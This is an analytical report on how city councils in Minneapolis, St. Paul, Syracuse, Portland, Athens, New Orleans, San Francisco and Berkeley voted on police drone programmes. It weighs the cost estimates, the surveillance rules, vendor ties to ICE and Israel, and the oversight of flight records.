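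On 16 July the Minneapolis council split 6-6, with Aisha Chughtai absent, and the tie defeated the contract for a trial of Skydio drones. Vetaw, Whiting, Pearll Warren, Michael Rainville, Elizabeth Shaffer and Linea Palmisano voted for it. Aurin Chowdhury, Jason Chavez, Jamal Osman, Elliott Payne, Robin Wonsley and Soren Stevenson voted against. Osman had supported the trial until he learned that ICE and the Israeli military used Skydio's drones. If he had not changed his mind, the contract would have passed 7-5.

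### The case for trying it

Supporters first pointed to the shortage of officers. Police took an average of 7 minutes 48 seconds to respond in north Minneapolis, according to *Minneapolis City Council rejects Skydio drone contract, citing past ICE sales* (Gupta, 2026). A drone could arrive sooner, warn officers about danger and save them some trips. Firefighters could use the video to find people who needed rescuing. Vetaw said that finding a missing person sooner "can make the difference between life and death" and that the trial was worth it if it saved one life.

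Whiting (2026), in *7.16.26 Scorecard*, argued that drones could prevent some tense encounters between police and residents. He had worked for the city as a police reform lawyer before joining the council, and experts had consistently told him that reducing such encounters is the way to reduce deaths. He gave the hypothetical example of an officer speeding towards a report of gunfire, who could slow down or turn back if a drone showed that the noise came from teenagers with fireworks.

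It is a good example, but the outcome depends on what the operator sees. The same camera could show a teenager holding something that looks like a gun, and officers would then arrive more alarmed than if they had known nothing.

Whiting agreed that the critics' concerns about civil liberties, data and over-policing were valid. He said he would have voted against a long-term paid contract because the city first needed better evidence and a large overhaul of its oversight rules. He supported the trial because it was short and free, and because any paid programme would need a separate council vote.

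Opponents doubted that the council could say no later. A student activist who attended the vote told Canizares that many members had said a trial would never end once it began. Nashville did end its drone trial after a public outcry. But Denver's mayor extended the city's Flock service after the council had voted against it, and in St. Paul, removing drones that police already used soon proved much harder than refusing them at the start.

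Todd Barnette, Minneapolis's community safety commissioner, said the trial would have produced local evidence in place of "assumptions". The flights could have begun on 20 July and would have ended in early October, so they would not have tested the drones in a Minnesota winter. St. Paul was also already collecting figures on the same company's drones a few miles away. The trial could still have added evidence of how Minneapolis's own police and dispatchers used them.

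### What Skydio's estimate shows

The supporters' main statistic came from Skydio. The Fourth Precinct, which covers north Minneapolis, sent the company data on its 2025 calls, including 33,402 in the two most urgent categories. Skydio calculated that its drones could have reached 4,643 of these within two minutes.

The city's presentation gave this as more than 17 percent, but as Stern pointed out, 4,643 is 13.9 percent of 33,402. The higher percentage would be right if the total were about 27,300 calls, so Skydio may have left out some kinds of call. The 4,643 calls come to about 13 a day, which is plausible for two drones if the calls don't come all at once.

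The estimate counts urgent calls from places that a drone at Fire Station 14 could reach quickly. A drone would probably have reached fewer of them, because it also has to be charged and available, and the weather has to be suitable for flying. The estimate also doesn't measure how many calls a drone could have helped with. Many urgent calls concern something indoors, where a drone outside can see little.

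The two-minute figure is also easy to confuse with the average police response time of 7 minutes 48 seconds. The drone would send a picture in two minutes, but the officer who can stop an assault or bandage a wound would still be driving. Officers would arrive sooner only if the drones saved them enough other trips.

Whiting reported that 11 percent of the calls St. Paul's drones answered turned out not to need an officer. If the same share held in Minneapolis, drones that reached all 4,643 calls would have spared officers roughly 510 trips in a year. That is between one and two a day, or about 1.5 percent of the precinct's urgent calls. Saving those trips might be worthwhile, but it would not do much about a staffing shortage. Drones might save more trips on minor complaints such as parking, which the estimate left out.

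### What better rules could answer

City policy could have addressed much of the concern about surveillance. Minneapolis could have banned filming protests, with no exceptions, set a date for deleting evidence from closed cases and limited flights to a list of urgent calls. The Saint Paul Police Department had already adopted some of these limits. Its *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Deployment and Use* (2026), in force since 12 June, bans collecting data on protests and using facial recognition, without the exceptions in state law.

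That policy permits flights over public events with a heightened risk. A protest is a public event, so an officer has to decide which rule applies. The police chief can change a department policy more easily than a council can change an ordinance.

Rules would be less effective against leaks. Three days before the Minneapolis vote, WIRED reported that hours of San Francisco police drone video had been open to anyone online. A seven-day limit reduces how much video can leak, but no policy can prevent every mistake.

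The objection about cost was the easiest to answer. When council members asked in May what a contract would cost after the trial, Deputy Chief Thomas Campbell admitted that police had no cost analysis. DroneXL (2026) reported that staff were supposed to return with cost projections before any formal action. The council could have required Skydio to state a price before the first flight, although residents who wanted the money spent on mental health care would still have opposed the programme. One resident complained about police overtime, and North News reported that the department had overspent its 2025 budget by $21 million.

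Distrust of the police was harder to address. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice, which began investigating after an officer murdered George Floyd, found that Minneapolis police had a pattern of bias and excessive force against Black and Native American residents. Jae Yates of the Twin Cities Coalition for Justice said that a department with this record could not be trusted to run a drone programme responsibly (Gupta, 2026, *Protesters condemn proposed Minneapolis drone contract over surveillance concerns*). Marvina Haynes, whose brother spent years in prison for a murder he did not commit, feared that police would expand the drones' uses once they had them. The trial's location added to the distrust. Stevenson found it "a little odd" to put the city's latest "Big Brother project" only on the north side.

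A stricter drone policy would not satisfy these critics, because they don't trust officers to follow it. Yates wanted real oversight and harsh consequences for officers who break the rules, and another organiser proposed an elected civilian commission. Those changes might eventually answer the objection, but the city could not have made them before the trial, which was due to start within days of the vote.

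Whiting and Yates were reacting to the same police record, but he concluded that the city should try anything that keeps officers away from tense encounters, while she concluded that it should not give officers more power. Which of them is right depends largely on whether drones would replace officers' visits or lead to more of them. The 75-day trial might have shown which would happen, but Skydio's estimate doesn't.

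### Skydio's other customers

Many opponents objected to Skydio because of its customers, and would have done so even if its drones had worked perfectly and its data had been secure. The company sent more than 100 short-range drones to the Israeli military after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. It also sold a drone to ICE for $25,000 in September 2025, according to a Forbes report that Gupta cites.

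Stevenson thought it naive to believe that ICE would not get Skydio's data. That worry about Minneapolis residents resembles the complaints about Flock, but the proposal included nothing like Flock's network search. Selling ICE a drone doesn't by itself give ICE access to a city's video. Immigration officers could still ask a local officer for a recording, as they did for plate searches in Washington state. Deleting recordings quickly and banning sharing would reduce that risk, though a court order might override the ban.

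Osman objected on moral grounds, regardless of where the video went. He said he could support drones, but only from a company with no contracts with "militaries that are killing other people". Sana Wazwaz of American Muslims for Palestine told the committee that choosing Skydio would make the city complicit in deaths in Gaza. Meredith Aby, an anti-war activist, added that it would contradict the council's 2024 resolution calling for a ceasefire there.

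Choosing another manufacturer could meet this objection, but no rule about flights, cameras or deletion could. The defeat is therefore less final than it looks, since Osman might well have provided the seventh vote for a drone from a company he found acceptable.

Mayor Jacob Frey answered that residents should not become "collateral damage because of geopolitics" and that refusing the trial would not send a message to Israel. Israel's government probably would not notice, but people can refuse to do business with a company without expecting to change anyone's behaviour, as they do when they avoid investing in tobacco. Frey's stronger point was that any harm from the refusal would fall on the city's own residents. Whiting also objected to the sales to Israel, but he thought his first duty was to protect people in Minneapolis.

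Vetaw said the council would soon find it impossible to refuse every company that works for a federal agency whose policies it opposes. This is a serious problem, since large suppliers of computers, software and vehicles commonly sell to the federal government too. Osman's standard was narrower than the one Vetaw described, but it could still exclude many companies.

The council could reply that it can refuse one company without boycotting them all. Flying a police drone is closer to what ICE and an army do with Skydio's products than using an office computer is. But when members first apply a standard on the day of a vote, companies and city staff get no warning. A purchasing rule that the council debated in advance would be fairer, and it would force members to decide which other contracts they were willing to lose.

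The police department also has fewer drones to choose from than it used to. Its existing drones come from DJI, a Chinese company, and Skydio's proposal was partly meant to replace them after the federal government barred DJI from selling in the United States.

### St. Paul's drones were already flying

St. Paul police have used Skydio drones since 2023. On 30 May 2026 they began launching them from three docks, at police headquarters, a district station and a fire station. The Saint Paul Police Department's *Docked Drone Program* (2026), a leaflet for the public, states that drones arrive four to seven minutes before officers. Combs (2026) reported that the department had counted 1,500 flights by early September and credited them with 75 arrests and with finding four suicidal people and a missing three-year-old. The figures don't show how many of these people police would have caught or found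 without drones.

The council had little say in how the programme began, and a dispute over plate readers drew attention to this. On 26 August members unanimously passed a nonbinding resolution against Flock, and the mayor and police chief agreed to remove the city's two cameras. Council President Rebecca Noecker complained that police had shared residents' data with 60 other agencies and that she had still not seen the Flock contract, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026). The county sheriff kept his ten cameras, which he called the most effective tool he had seen in 40 years.

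Activists then looked for the Skydio drone contract, could not find it either, and rallied outside City Hall to demand its release, the Spokesman-Recorder reported. Beryl Lipton of EFF told Combs (2026) that every addition to a surveillance network worsens the privacy problems of the whole network, and that the public needs firm limits on where the information goes.

Police needed the council's approval to seek a $200,000 Justice Department grant, which would have expanded the programme until the end of 2028. Deputy Chief Kurt Hallstrom told members on 2 September that each drone could fly for 20 minutes and up to two miles, so the docks did not cover the whole city. He said police had no other money for more. Noecker said residents asked her whether there was a drone outside their window. "It's certainly not ours," Hallstrom replied, according to Power 104.7 FM's *St. Paul City Council hesitant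 over grant application* (2026). He said police flew only in response to calls, published each flight within 12 hours and did not share the data with other agencies.

His answers covered several concerns that Minneapolis residents had raised. But Molly Coleman, one of two members who had already decided to vote no, objected to how the city was making decisions. She wanted the council to settle its overall approach to surveillance instead of approving contracts and grants one at a time. The grant had also been on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that the council passes together with little public comment.

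Two days before the vote, police received a call about an autistic child struggling in a pond. A drone arrived two minutes before the first officers and guided one of them to the child, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul City Council blocks expansion of police drone program*. Sergeant Matt St. Sauver said the pond was in a wooded area that officers seldom visit. The department released a video of the rescue the day before the meeting. Wyatt Miller, an opponent of the programme, called the release lobbying.

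The rescue is good evidence that a drone can help officers find someone in an unfamiliar place. It is weaker evidence for the grant, because the rescue relied on an existing drone and the council was not voting on the existing drones. The best argument for expansion is that a child in a part of the city beyond the docks' range would not have had the same help.

On 9 September the council withdrew the grant request. Noecker said members would not authorise it and needed more information from police, but the council did not specify what. MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026) reported that many of the protesters in the room opposed Skydio's ties to Israel. The council's stated reasons were about police answers and oversight, which the department could address without changing its vendor.

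The withdrawal left the three docks in operation, so the St. Paul drones would keep flying unless someone acted to stop them. Miller said that opponents still had to bring the existing programme into public debate. In Minneapolis, a tied vote was enough to keep the drones out because the contract needed a majority. Apparently, neither council had voted again on these drones by early December.

On 9 November, Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). St. Paul's drones were already part of a $350,000 package of Axon equipment that included body cameras, dashboard cameras and Tasers, and Minneapolis had planned to store its drone video on Axon's Evidence.com. A city that refuses Skydio's drones for moral reasons may therefore still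 be a customer of the company that sells them.

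## Drone votes in Syracuse, Portland, Athens and New Orleans

The Minneapolis council voted before its police had any response drones. Councils in Syracuse, New York; Portland, Maine; Athens, Ohio; and New Orleans voted on drones at other stages and with outside funding available, and only Athens has a refusal still in effect.

| | Price | Who pays | Other drones available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse | $250,000 for hardware, just over $57,000 for software | The city, with a state grant deadline in play | The police SWAT team's |
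| Portland | $45,316 | Federal forfeiture funds | Neighbouring departments' |
| Athens | About $300,000 | The city, which the state would repay in 2028 | The county sheriff's |
| New Orleans | $250,000, plus $500,000 outside the council's vote | A French Quarter district and private donors | The police department's own, since 2024 |

### Syracuse bought drones it could not fly

On 12 November 2024 Syracuse's Common Council unanimously approved $250,000 for drones from Axon that would fly to emergency calls. Central Current, a local news site, reported that Deputy Chief Richard Shoff could not say that week what each drone would cost or when police would start using them.

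Syracuse had skipped review by its Surveillance Technology Working Group, which Mayor Ben Walsh had set up to examine such equipment. Police argued that the new drones merely extended the ones they already flew for SWAT operations or on a tether. Johannes Himmelreich, a member of the group, said this was like comparing "a car and a cable car", according to DroneXL (2025). The mayor's office relented in December and ordered the review. The public comments that followed set a record for the city, and more than 67 percent were negative.

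By then the council's only remaining decision was whether to approve a separate five-year contract for Axon's software, without which the drones could not fly. In March 2025 police urged the council to approve the contract before a state grant deadline. The working group had just finished its report, but Central Current found that councillors had not received it.

Police had first described the drones as a tool for active shooters, searches and hostage crises, but in April they proposed sending them to "any and all 911 calls", which would include calls about noise and vandalism. Councillor Corey Williams said the department's test for a flight, whether it would "enhance public safety", sounded like "carte blanche". An online petition, *Stop Drone Surveillance in Syracuse*, warned that a 911 call could become a pretext for surveillance that police could not otherwise carry out.

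Chol Majok, who chaired the council's public safety committee, held back the software in March, April, July and November 2025, saying each time that the policy needed more work. Police also wanted drones for uses beyond the contested ones. In September, Shoff told councillors that a drone with a thermal camera could help find a missing child in the woods, according to WRVO's *Syracuse police proposed drone program stirs up privacy concerns* (2025). A policy limited to such calls might well have passed. Police promised a revised policy, but it had not arrived seven weeks later.

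The council does not appear to have voted on the software since. If so, the drones have sat unused for two years of a contract that runs through 2030. But the councillors have not turned against Axon or police cameras in general. In November 2026 they voted 6-3 to let police put Axon's plate readers at seven sites on state highways, according to *Syracuse Common Council approves installation sites for seven license-plate readers* (Reinhardt, 2026).

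### Portland's two votes

Maine, like California, requires an elected body to approve a police drone before the department can acquire it. In July 2024, Portland's police chief, Mark Dubois, asked a council committee for a single Skydio drone, sold through Axon, to use in missing-person searches, standoffs and crash scenes. He said his department was "significantly understaffed". The drone would cost about $16,500, and software, training and servicing would bring the total to $45,316. The committee advanced the request that September (Tomic, 2024, *Portland City Council Committee Split on Police Drone*).

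The city council in Portland, Maine, rejected the police drone purchase on 17 November 2025. Most reports, including Vince's *City Council Grounds Maine Police Drone Program Before it Takes Off* (2025), give the vote as 4-3 against. Citizen Portal's *Portland council rejects drone purchase after hours of public concern* (2025) reports instead that the purchase won three of the five votes required by council rules.

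Both versions can be right. In November, three of the seven members who voted supported the drone, and the other four evidently opposed it. The rules required five votes, so the purchase would have failed even with a 4-3 majority. Opponents then moved to postpone the matter indefinitely, which would have killed it for the rest of the council year. That motion won 4-3 but also fell short of five votes, so the proposal could return for another vote. Citizen Portal's summary is machine-written from the meeting video and carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, but DroneXL's *Portland, Maine City Council Votes Again on Police Drone* (2026) also says the proposal survived because a second motion to shelve it for good had failed.

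The deciding objection was that Portland had no protections of its own. Councillor Wesley Pelletier said he trusted the department now but did not want to "sign that check for the next couple of decades" without such protections, DroneXL reported. Others worried about Axon, which has a contract with the Department of Homeland Security and would store the video. City staff answered that Portland owned its data under its agreement with Axon and that the company could see footage only for limited technical support.

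On 2 March 2026 the council approved the same purchase at the same price. Its order bars police from using the drone to watch people exercising their rights to free speech and assembly, which state law already forbade. Maine also requires a warrant for most criminal investigations by drone and a written local policy before the first flight. Portland's police had not yet written that policy when the council voted, according to DroneXL (2026), so Pelletier's condition was only partly met.

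### Athens and the two-week offer

Ohio's transportation department offered Athens, a small university city, a place in a pilot programme that uses drones as first responders. The state would cover all the costs for two years, but the city would have to pay about $300,000 upfront and wait until 2028 to be reimbursed. The city had only a couple of weeks to decide.

An Athens City Council committee considered the police drone offer on 9 February 2026, but nobody seconded the motion to send it to the full council. The council took it up the following week anyway, sitting as a committee of the whole. Residents filled the chamber, some holding "NO DRONES" signs, and after a three-and-a-half-hour meeting the council voted 5-2 against going forward, according to Athens Independent's *Police drones proposal crashes again in Athens City Council*.

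The possibility that immigration officers would get the video seems to have weighed most. Council member Beth Clodfelter had received 17 emails against the drones, at least a dozen of which mentioned ICE. Michael Wood had received 25 emails, all opposed. He pointed to House Bill 26, a proposed state law that would require cities to cooperate with immigration enforcement, and argued that it would override any privacy rules Athens adopted.

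The bill would also let the state withhold money from cities that did not comply. Athens would have waited two years for the state to repay $300,000, so a dispute over immigration might have put that repayment at risk too. It is uncertain whether the penalty would apply to a grant like this one, but the city would already have paid if the state withheld the money.

Paul Isherwood and Alan Swank cast the votes in favour. Isherwood said the drones would improve emergency response at little final cost, and that the city would not have to keep paying after two years. But the proposal did not require another council vote at that point, and Swank himself suggested amending it to require yearly renewal, according to WOUB's *Athens City Council has rejected the expansion of a drone program*. With more time, the council could have considered that change properly.

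Council members kept working on one part of the package, a civil-liberties policy covering drones, body cameras and plate readers. The draft sets minimum rules on warrants, storage and access, prohibits facial recognition and bars police from recording people solely for protesting or worshipping. The council planned to take it up again in committee. Athens could have rules in place before its police have drones, the reverse of the order in Syracuse.

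### New Orleans and the missing flight records

New Orleans police began flying drones in 2024 and have used them to watch Mardi Gras crowds and street parades, and to help with crashes, rescues and searches for suspects. From the start, the department had a written policy that required internal reviewers to check flight records every quarter and publish a summary, including whether each use followed the rules and achieved its purpose.

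The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones) Annual Report* for 2025 counts 916 flights. The department concludes that drones can often reach a scene before an officer, but pilots recorded whether the drone arrived first for only 65 flights, and it did in 42 of them. The question would not apply to a training flight or a parade, but the report does not show how many of the other 851 flights were of that kind.

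Campaigners who obtained the underlying data found bigger gaps. Romero and Whittington (2026), in *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage*, examined 1,000 flight records up to the end of January 2026 for the local group Eye on Surveillance and the ACLU of Louisiana. About 94 percent lacked a supervisor's approval and 93 percent lacked details of the incident. One of the few reasons recorded for a flight was that a homeless person was blocking the sidewalk. The next 187 records had no incident details and no longer included a column for the supervisor.

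### Money from outside the council

In January 2026, while these records went unfilled, police asked the French Quarter Management District, which helps pay for security in the historic centre, for $740,000 to buy up to four drones that could launch from docks and respond to 911 calls. The district agreed to pay for one, at $250,000.

The council approved that spending 4-3. Kasakove (2026) dates the vote to April, while 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* dates it to 24 June. City records show that the French Quarter's economic development district approved the money in April. New Orleans City Council's *City Council Regular Meeting Summary* (2026) describes the June ordinances as moving funds already appropriated into the correct account.

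Kasakove reported in August that the New Orleans Police & Justice Foundation, a private group that supports the department, had promised another $500,000 for three more drones. Its leaders had made the commitment before the district's vote in March, but nobody had announced it. The two sums total $750,000, slightly more than police had originally requested. The district's decision to fund only one drone therefore did not limit the programme to one, and the council's narrow vote covered a third of the money.

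Rafael Goyeneche, president of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, defended the expansion as a way to cope with a shortage of officers and said "you don't pay overtime to drones." But the department has to pay the officers who pilot them, and its ten pilots in 2025 included homicide and narcotics officers.

New Orleans police posted online a drone manual dated 21 June that allowed weapons on drones if the superintendent approved in writing. Eye on Surveillance alerted council members, and by 1 July a new version banned weapons. Police said the earlier text was only a draft. The new version also dropped the quarterly internal review and the requirement for a written agreement before police could fly a drone for another agency.

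### What New Orleans police must now report

On 6 August 2026 the council unanimously passed an ordinance on flight reporting, which all its members co-sponsored. A department can rewrite its own manual, as New Orleans police had done twice that summer, but it cannot rewrite an ordinance. The text in Willard (2026), in *Amendment to Ordinance No. 35,523*, sets out three duties:

- Every quarter, police must report to a council committee in public on significant changes in the number and purposes of flights, breaches of policy, safety and equipment problems, attachments, and the agencies that asked for drones.
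- Every month, they must give the council their flight logs as raw data.
- They must also publish data on each flight. This includes the takeoff point, time, length, purpose and outcome, the names of the operator and supervisor, and whether the drone was answering an emergency call as a first responder.

Willard, the council's vice president, added the supervisor's name and the requesting agency by amendment. Listing the supervisor restores a column that had disappeared from the records. Listing the requesting agency would show whether police were flying drones for, say, a federal agency, now that the manual no longer requires a written agreement.

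Council member Lesli Harris worried that drones might be filming homes and courtyards, but the required data can't show whether they are. It includes a flight's takeoff point and duration, but not its route or where the camera pointed. The ordinance also drops the arrest and demographic information that the 2024 policy called for in criminal investigations, and it sets no penalty for blank entries. Since pilots left most of the old forms blank, a penalty may matter more than requiring more information. Romero and Whittington wanted the city to suspend the programme until it had binding rules with consequences for breaking them.

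On 31 August, hours after the two groups put that case to a council committee, police launched a public dashboard. It maps where and when drones have flown and lists a case number and type of use for each flight, according to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026). The map may partly answer Harris, and the case numbers let a reporter check whether a flight matched a real call. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick called the critics "a minority voice" and cited a survey in which most people supported police use of new technology. The survey is relevant to whether the city should have drones, but not to whether pilots complete their records.

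In mid-August, the first report under the ordinance was due in the coming weeks, and the department was still waiting for equipment for its first response drone. Police do not appear to have published a report since.

### Refusing a drone when others are nearby

In Portland, Councillor Kate Sykes argued that refusing to buy a drone would not stop police from using them and would leave the city with less control over them. Portland police already borrowed drones, and 22 other Maine agencies had their own. Owning one would let the city decide how to store and release its footage. DroneXL went further and described borrowed drones as flying with no local oversight, which seems overstated because the same state law binds the departments that lend them, and the state's police academy requires a report of every flight.

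Sykes's argument works best for drones like those Portland was buying, which officers use for an occasional search or standoff. A neighbouring agency's drone can do the same job, so a refusal changes little except who keeps the video. The argument works less well for drones that launch from a dock to answer 911 calls. Athens firefighters might borrow the sheriff's drone to look for a lost hiker, but the sheriff is unlikely to send it to every report of a car break-in. The council prevented those routine flights by refusing the state pilot, but it did not stop the sheriff's office from using drones to observe protesters, as the office had already done. A city policy probably could not bind a county sheriff.

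Buying in stages helped the Syracuse council more than its review process did. Councillors had approved the drones before the working group saw them, and they could reconsider only because Axon sold the software under a separate contract. If the first contract had included the software, the unanimous vote in November 2024 would have been their last. A council that buys drones and software together will usually have to ask for the policy before the purchase.

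## California's public votes on police drones

AB 481, a 2021 California law, classifies any remotely piloted aircraft as military equipment and requires police to get an elected body's approval of a written policy before acquiring one. Syracuse, by contrast, approved its drones before anyone had reviewed the policy for them. A California policy must state what police may use the equipment for and how residents can complain about it. The elected body must also find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.

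Police then report on the equipment every year, and they need approval again before using it for a new purpose. The approval requirement is especially important for drones, because a department that bought one for armed standoffs can send it to noise complaints without buying anything new.

The law gives opponents a scheduled hearing, a document to examine and a chance to speak. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) credits it, along with privacy lawsuits, with turning routine hearings into high-stakes fights in San Francisco, Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton. ACLU of Northern California's *Community Opposition to the Proposed Acquisition of Drones* (2024) is a template letter that campaigners can use by filling in the name of their city. DroneXL (2025) reported that one California department withdrew a request merely to research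 drones in October 2025 after organised opposition. The site left open whether this showed effective oversight or an obstacle to adopting a useful tool.

### San Francisco's drones outgrow their policy

In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which let police use drones and other surveillance technology. Police bought six drones that May for $35,000, which gave them air support for the first time in 24 years, according to KQED. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker peace organisation, argued in *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* that the purchase was unlawful because AB 481, a state law, overrides a local measure. The dates support the complaint, since police flight logs begin on 16 May 2024 and the policy that the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, eventually approved is dated 3 September.

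San Francisco's police drone programme then grew from roughly 50 flights a month in 2024 to 700 in 2026. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*, a Spanish-language article for EFF, count about 350 flights in 2024, more than 1,100 in the first eight months of 2025 and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026. Melendez and Myers (2026), in *A look at SFPD's new drone program*, found a similar rate in the flight logs, more than 600 a month. In June 2025 police accepted a $9.4 million donation to expand the programme and add ten takeoff sites, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025).

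The approved policy covered vehicle pursuits, active criminal investigations and other listed uses, but not patrol. The department's annual report for 2025 disclosed about 1,122 flights for purposes that included patrol, training and simulations. In June 2026, the supervisors unanimously accepted that report and authorised "continued use" as it described.

*Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office that the ACLU of Northern California and 13 other groups joined, argues that the supervisors' resolution was not enough. AB 481 requires an ordinance before the new use begins, and the supervisors passed the resolution afterwards. The flight total includes both patrols and training, so it doesn't show how often police patrolled. The procedural argument holds regardless of the number, though the supervisors could answer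 it for future flights by passing an ordinance.

### The leaked video

In July 2026, WIRED reported that for about six months, anyone who found a link for sharing Skydio drone video could watch San Francisco police feeds without logging in. According to the Public Defender's letter, the link exposed colour and thermal video, the drones' locations, details identifying the pilots, and scenes of detentions, homes and homeless people.

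In MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on controversial police drone use plan*, WIRED's Dhruv Mehrotra said the video showed drones following cars across the city and hovering over people who seemed unaware of them, and that a single flight captured hundreds of people with no connection to the incident. *Leaked SFPD drone feeds expose a widening surveillance dragnet in San Francisco* (2026), in the community newspaper San Francisco Bay View, contrasts this "routine urban monitoring" with the department's stated uses.

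The video doesn't prove that police broke their own rules, since a drone flying to a robbery will film everyone along the way unless the pilot points the camera elsewhere. But it did reveal what the camera saw, which the public flight logs leave out. The logs give the reason, place and length of each flight. Mehrotra himself called the department fairly transparent about its flight data.

### The Police Commission and the new order

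The San Francisco Police Department was meanwhile asking the Police Commission, its civilian oversight body, to adopt a general order on drones. The department's June draft, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would let officers use a drone "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", with exceptions such as harassment, discrimination and using the drone as a weapon. A pilot could also close a call without an officer going to the scene.

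Proposition E requires public consultation before the commission changes police procedures, but the chief can waive it. Chief Derrick Lew waived it on 30 June in *DGO 10.12* (Lew, 2026), citing the need for immediate action and the feedback the city had already received on drones, although that feedback concerned a narrower policy.

The Department of Police Accountability, the city agency that investigates complaints against officers, proposed nine changes. Police agreed to put one of them, on audits, in a separate document and rejected the rest, for reasons given in the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*. The department regards a drone as an extension of an officer's eyes. Officers may look at whatever is visible from a public place, and the U.S. Supreme Court has let them look down from a lawful altitude, so in its view pilots need no special privacy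 rules. The department added that it would welcome a court ruling on drones. It also cited the 54 percent of voters who backed Proposition E, though they voted before police owned any drones.

At a hearing on 2 September the commission declined to approve the draft. The department's policy director, Asja Steeves, said the public had already had its say at the Board of Supervisors. Commissioner Kevin Benedicto replied that the community's concerns were real and that "we have a hostile federal government", which might seek video of, for example, protesters outside an ICE office. Captain Stephen Jonas told the commissioners that police had closed the leak but did not know whether anyone else had seen the video. The commission's president, C. Don Clay, a retired judge appointed by the mayor, gave police until the end of the month to respond to the critics, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying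 policy faces backlash* (2026).

San Francisco's police commission passed an amended drone order 5-1 on 14 October. Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, reports that the order bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant for using a drone to look into a home or an enclosed private yard. It permits flights for "public safety", active criminal investigations and training. Kafton (2026), in *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*, reports that critics said the order did not go far enough.

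The warrant rule is an improvement, and it matches a 1985 California Supreme Court ruling that protects backyards from aerial surveillance more than federal law does. The ban on general surveillance is harder to assess, because almost any patrol could count as "public safety". The order still needed the supervisors' approval, and they had apparently not voted by early December.

### Berkeley's proposal and its reviewers

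Across the bay, Berkeley police asked for narrower powers. Their draft policy listed 13 emergency uses. As written, it required the watch commander, the chief and the city manager to approve each use, which would be hard to do for a drone meant to arrive within minutes. Police would publish information about each flight within 14 days and delete video with no value as evidence within 60 days.

The city's Police Accountability Board asked the UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center to review the plan. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026) advised the city to reject the plan. It compared the proposal with other cities' policies and with constitutional and state law. It also checked police claims against public crime figures, published research and others' analyses of flight logs.

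Its main test used San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police count as solved. For robbery, assault and burglary, where police often used drones, the rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points from 2023 to 2024 and 3.9 points the next year. For rape, arson and larceny, where they seldom used drones, it rose by an average of 1.2 points and then 7.1 points. Maftah concluded that clearance rates did worse for the crimes with many drone flights than for the others.

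But that result depends on arson, whose clearance rate jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 percent. Without arson, the average gain in the comparison group falls from about 2.6 percentage points to 1.7, and crimes with many drone flights show a slightly larger gain. The "before" period also includes more than seven months in which police were already flying drones. Maftah warns that the comparison is descriptive and cannot show cause. The comparison supports her view that police had not proved their case, but it is not evidence that drones hurt investigations.

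In 2017 the sheriffs of Alameda and Contra Costa counties flew drones over peaceful protests in Berkeley and Richmond. Maftah adds that departments have labelled such flights "public safety", a phrase San Francisco's amended order also uses, to avoid warrants and public-records requests. San Francisco police also flew drones over Pride, the Outside Lands music festival and a skateboarding event, according to Gazetteer SF. Maftah therefore wanted Berkeley to ban flights over assemblies and to write limits into the purchase contract as well as the policy.

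### Which neighbourhoods the drones fly over

San Francisco's police drone flights cluster in the Tenderloin, the Mission, SoMa and Bayview, which Maftah describes as the areas with the most minority and low-income residents. Her presentation maps the flights but does not compare them with the number of emergency calls from each area, so it can't show whether police chose these areas or answered calls from them.

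Better evidence comes from Chula Vista, the city with the oldest programme. WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 flight records there and found that drones spent more time over the poorer west side. Police said the west side makes more 911 calls, and WIRED confirmed that this largely explains the difference, according to Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*. Some west-side residents complained that drones followed them or lingered over their backyards, but support for the programme was strongest among the lower-income residents whom drones were most likely to film. Drones had flown over one man's apartment complex more than 300 times, and he said they made him feel safer after a stranger tried to take his child.

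Drones can film some residents more than others even when pilots are unbiased, because they record the people near a call, regardless of who made it, and everyone who lives between the dock and the busiest streets. This may be justified for a kidnapping, but it is harder to justify for a complaint about loud music. Fairness therefore depends a great deal on which kinds of calls police answer with drones. In San Francisco, 78 percent of drone missions concerned property crime, according to Maftah.

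If Berkeley's council would not reject the drones, Maftah wanted it to impose conditions in three stages:

- An independent assessment would cover constitutional risks, the likely effect on different neighbourhoods and the full cost of the programme.
- A 12-month trial would then cover only violent crime, fires and search and rescue. The city would control the video, the vendor would have no access to it, and the trial would end automatically.
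- Before the first flight, the council would pass an ordinance defining success.

During the trial, police would also record the demographics of the places they flew over and keep to a cap on flights in each census tract, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for statistics. Excluding property crime would have ruled out more than three-quarters of San Francisco's missions, so it would probably reduce flights more than the cap would. A cap could leave a neighbourhood with many emergencies without a drone late in the month, unless the city exempted threats to life.

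Berkeley's Police Accountability Board was less hostile to drones than its reviewer. Its draft letter to the council, in the board's *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026), set conditions for approval. The board thought police had not yet supplied evidence for the finding that AB 481 requires, and asked how often they had needed a view from the air and how long they had waited for outside helicopters. It also found that the yearly lease for the response drones was $100,000 in one document and $125,000 in another, and that the radar was either included or cost $150,000 a year. At the higher prices, the programme would cost about $277,000 a year once it was running.

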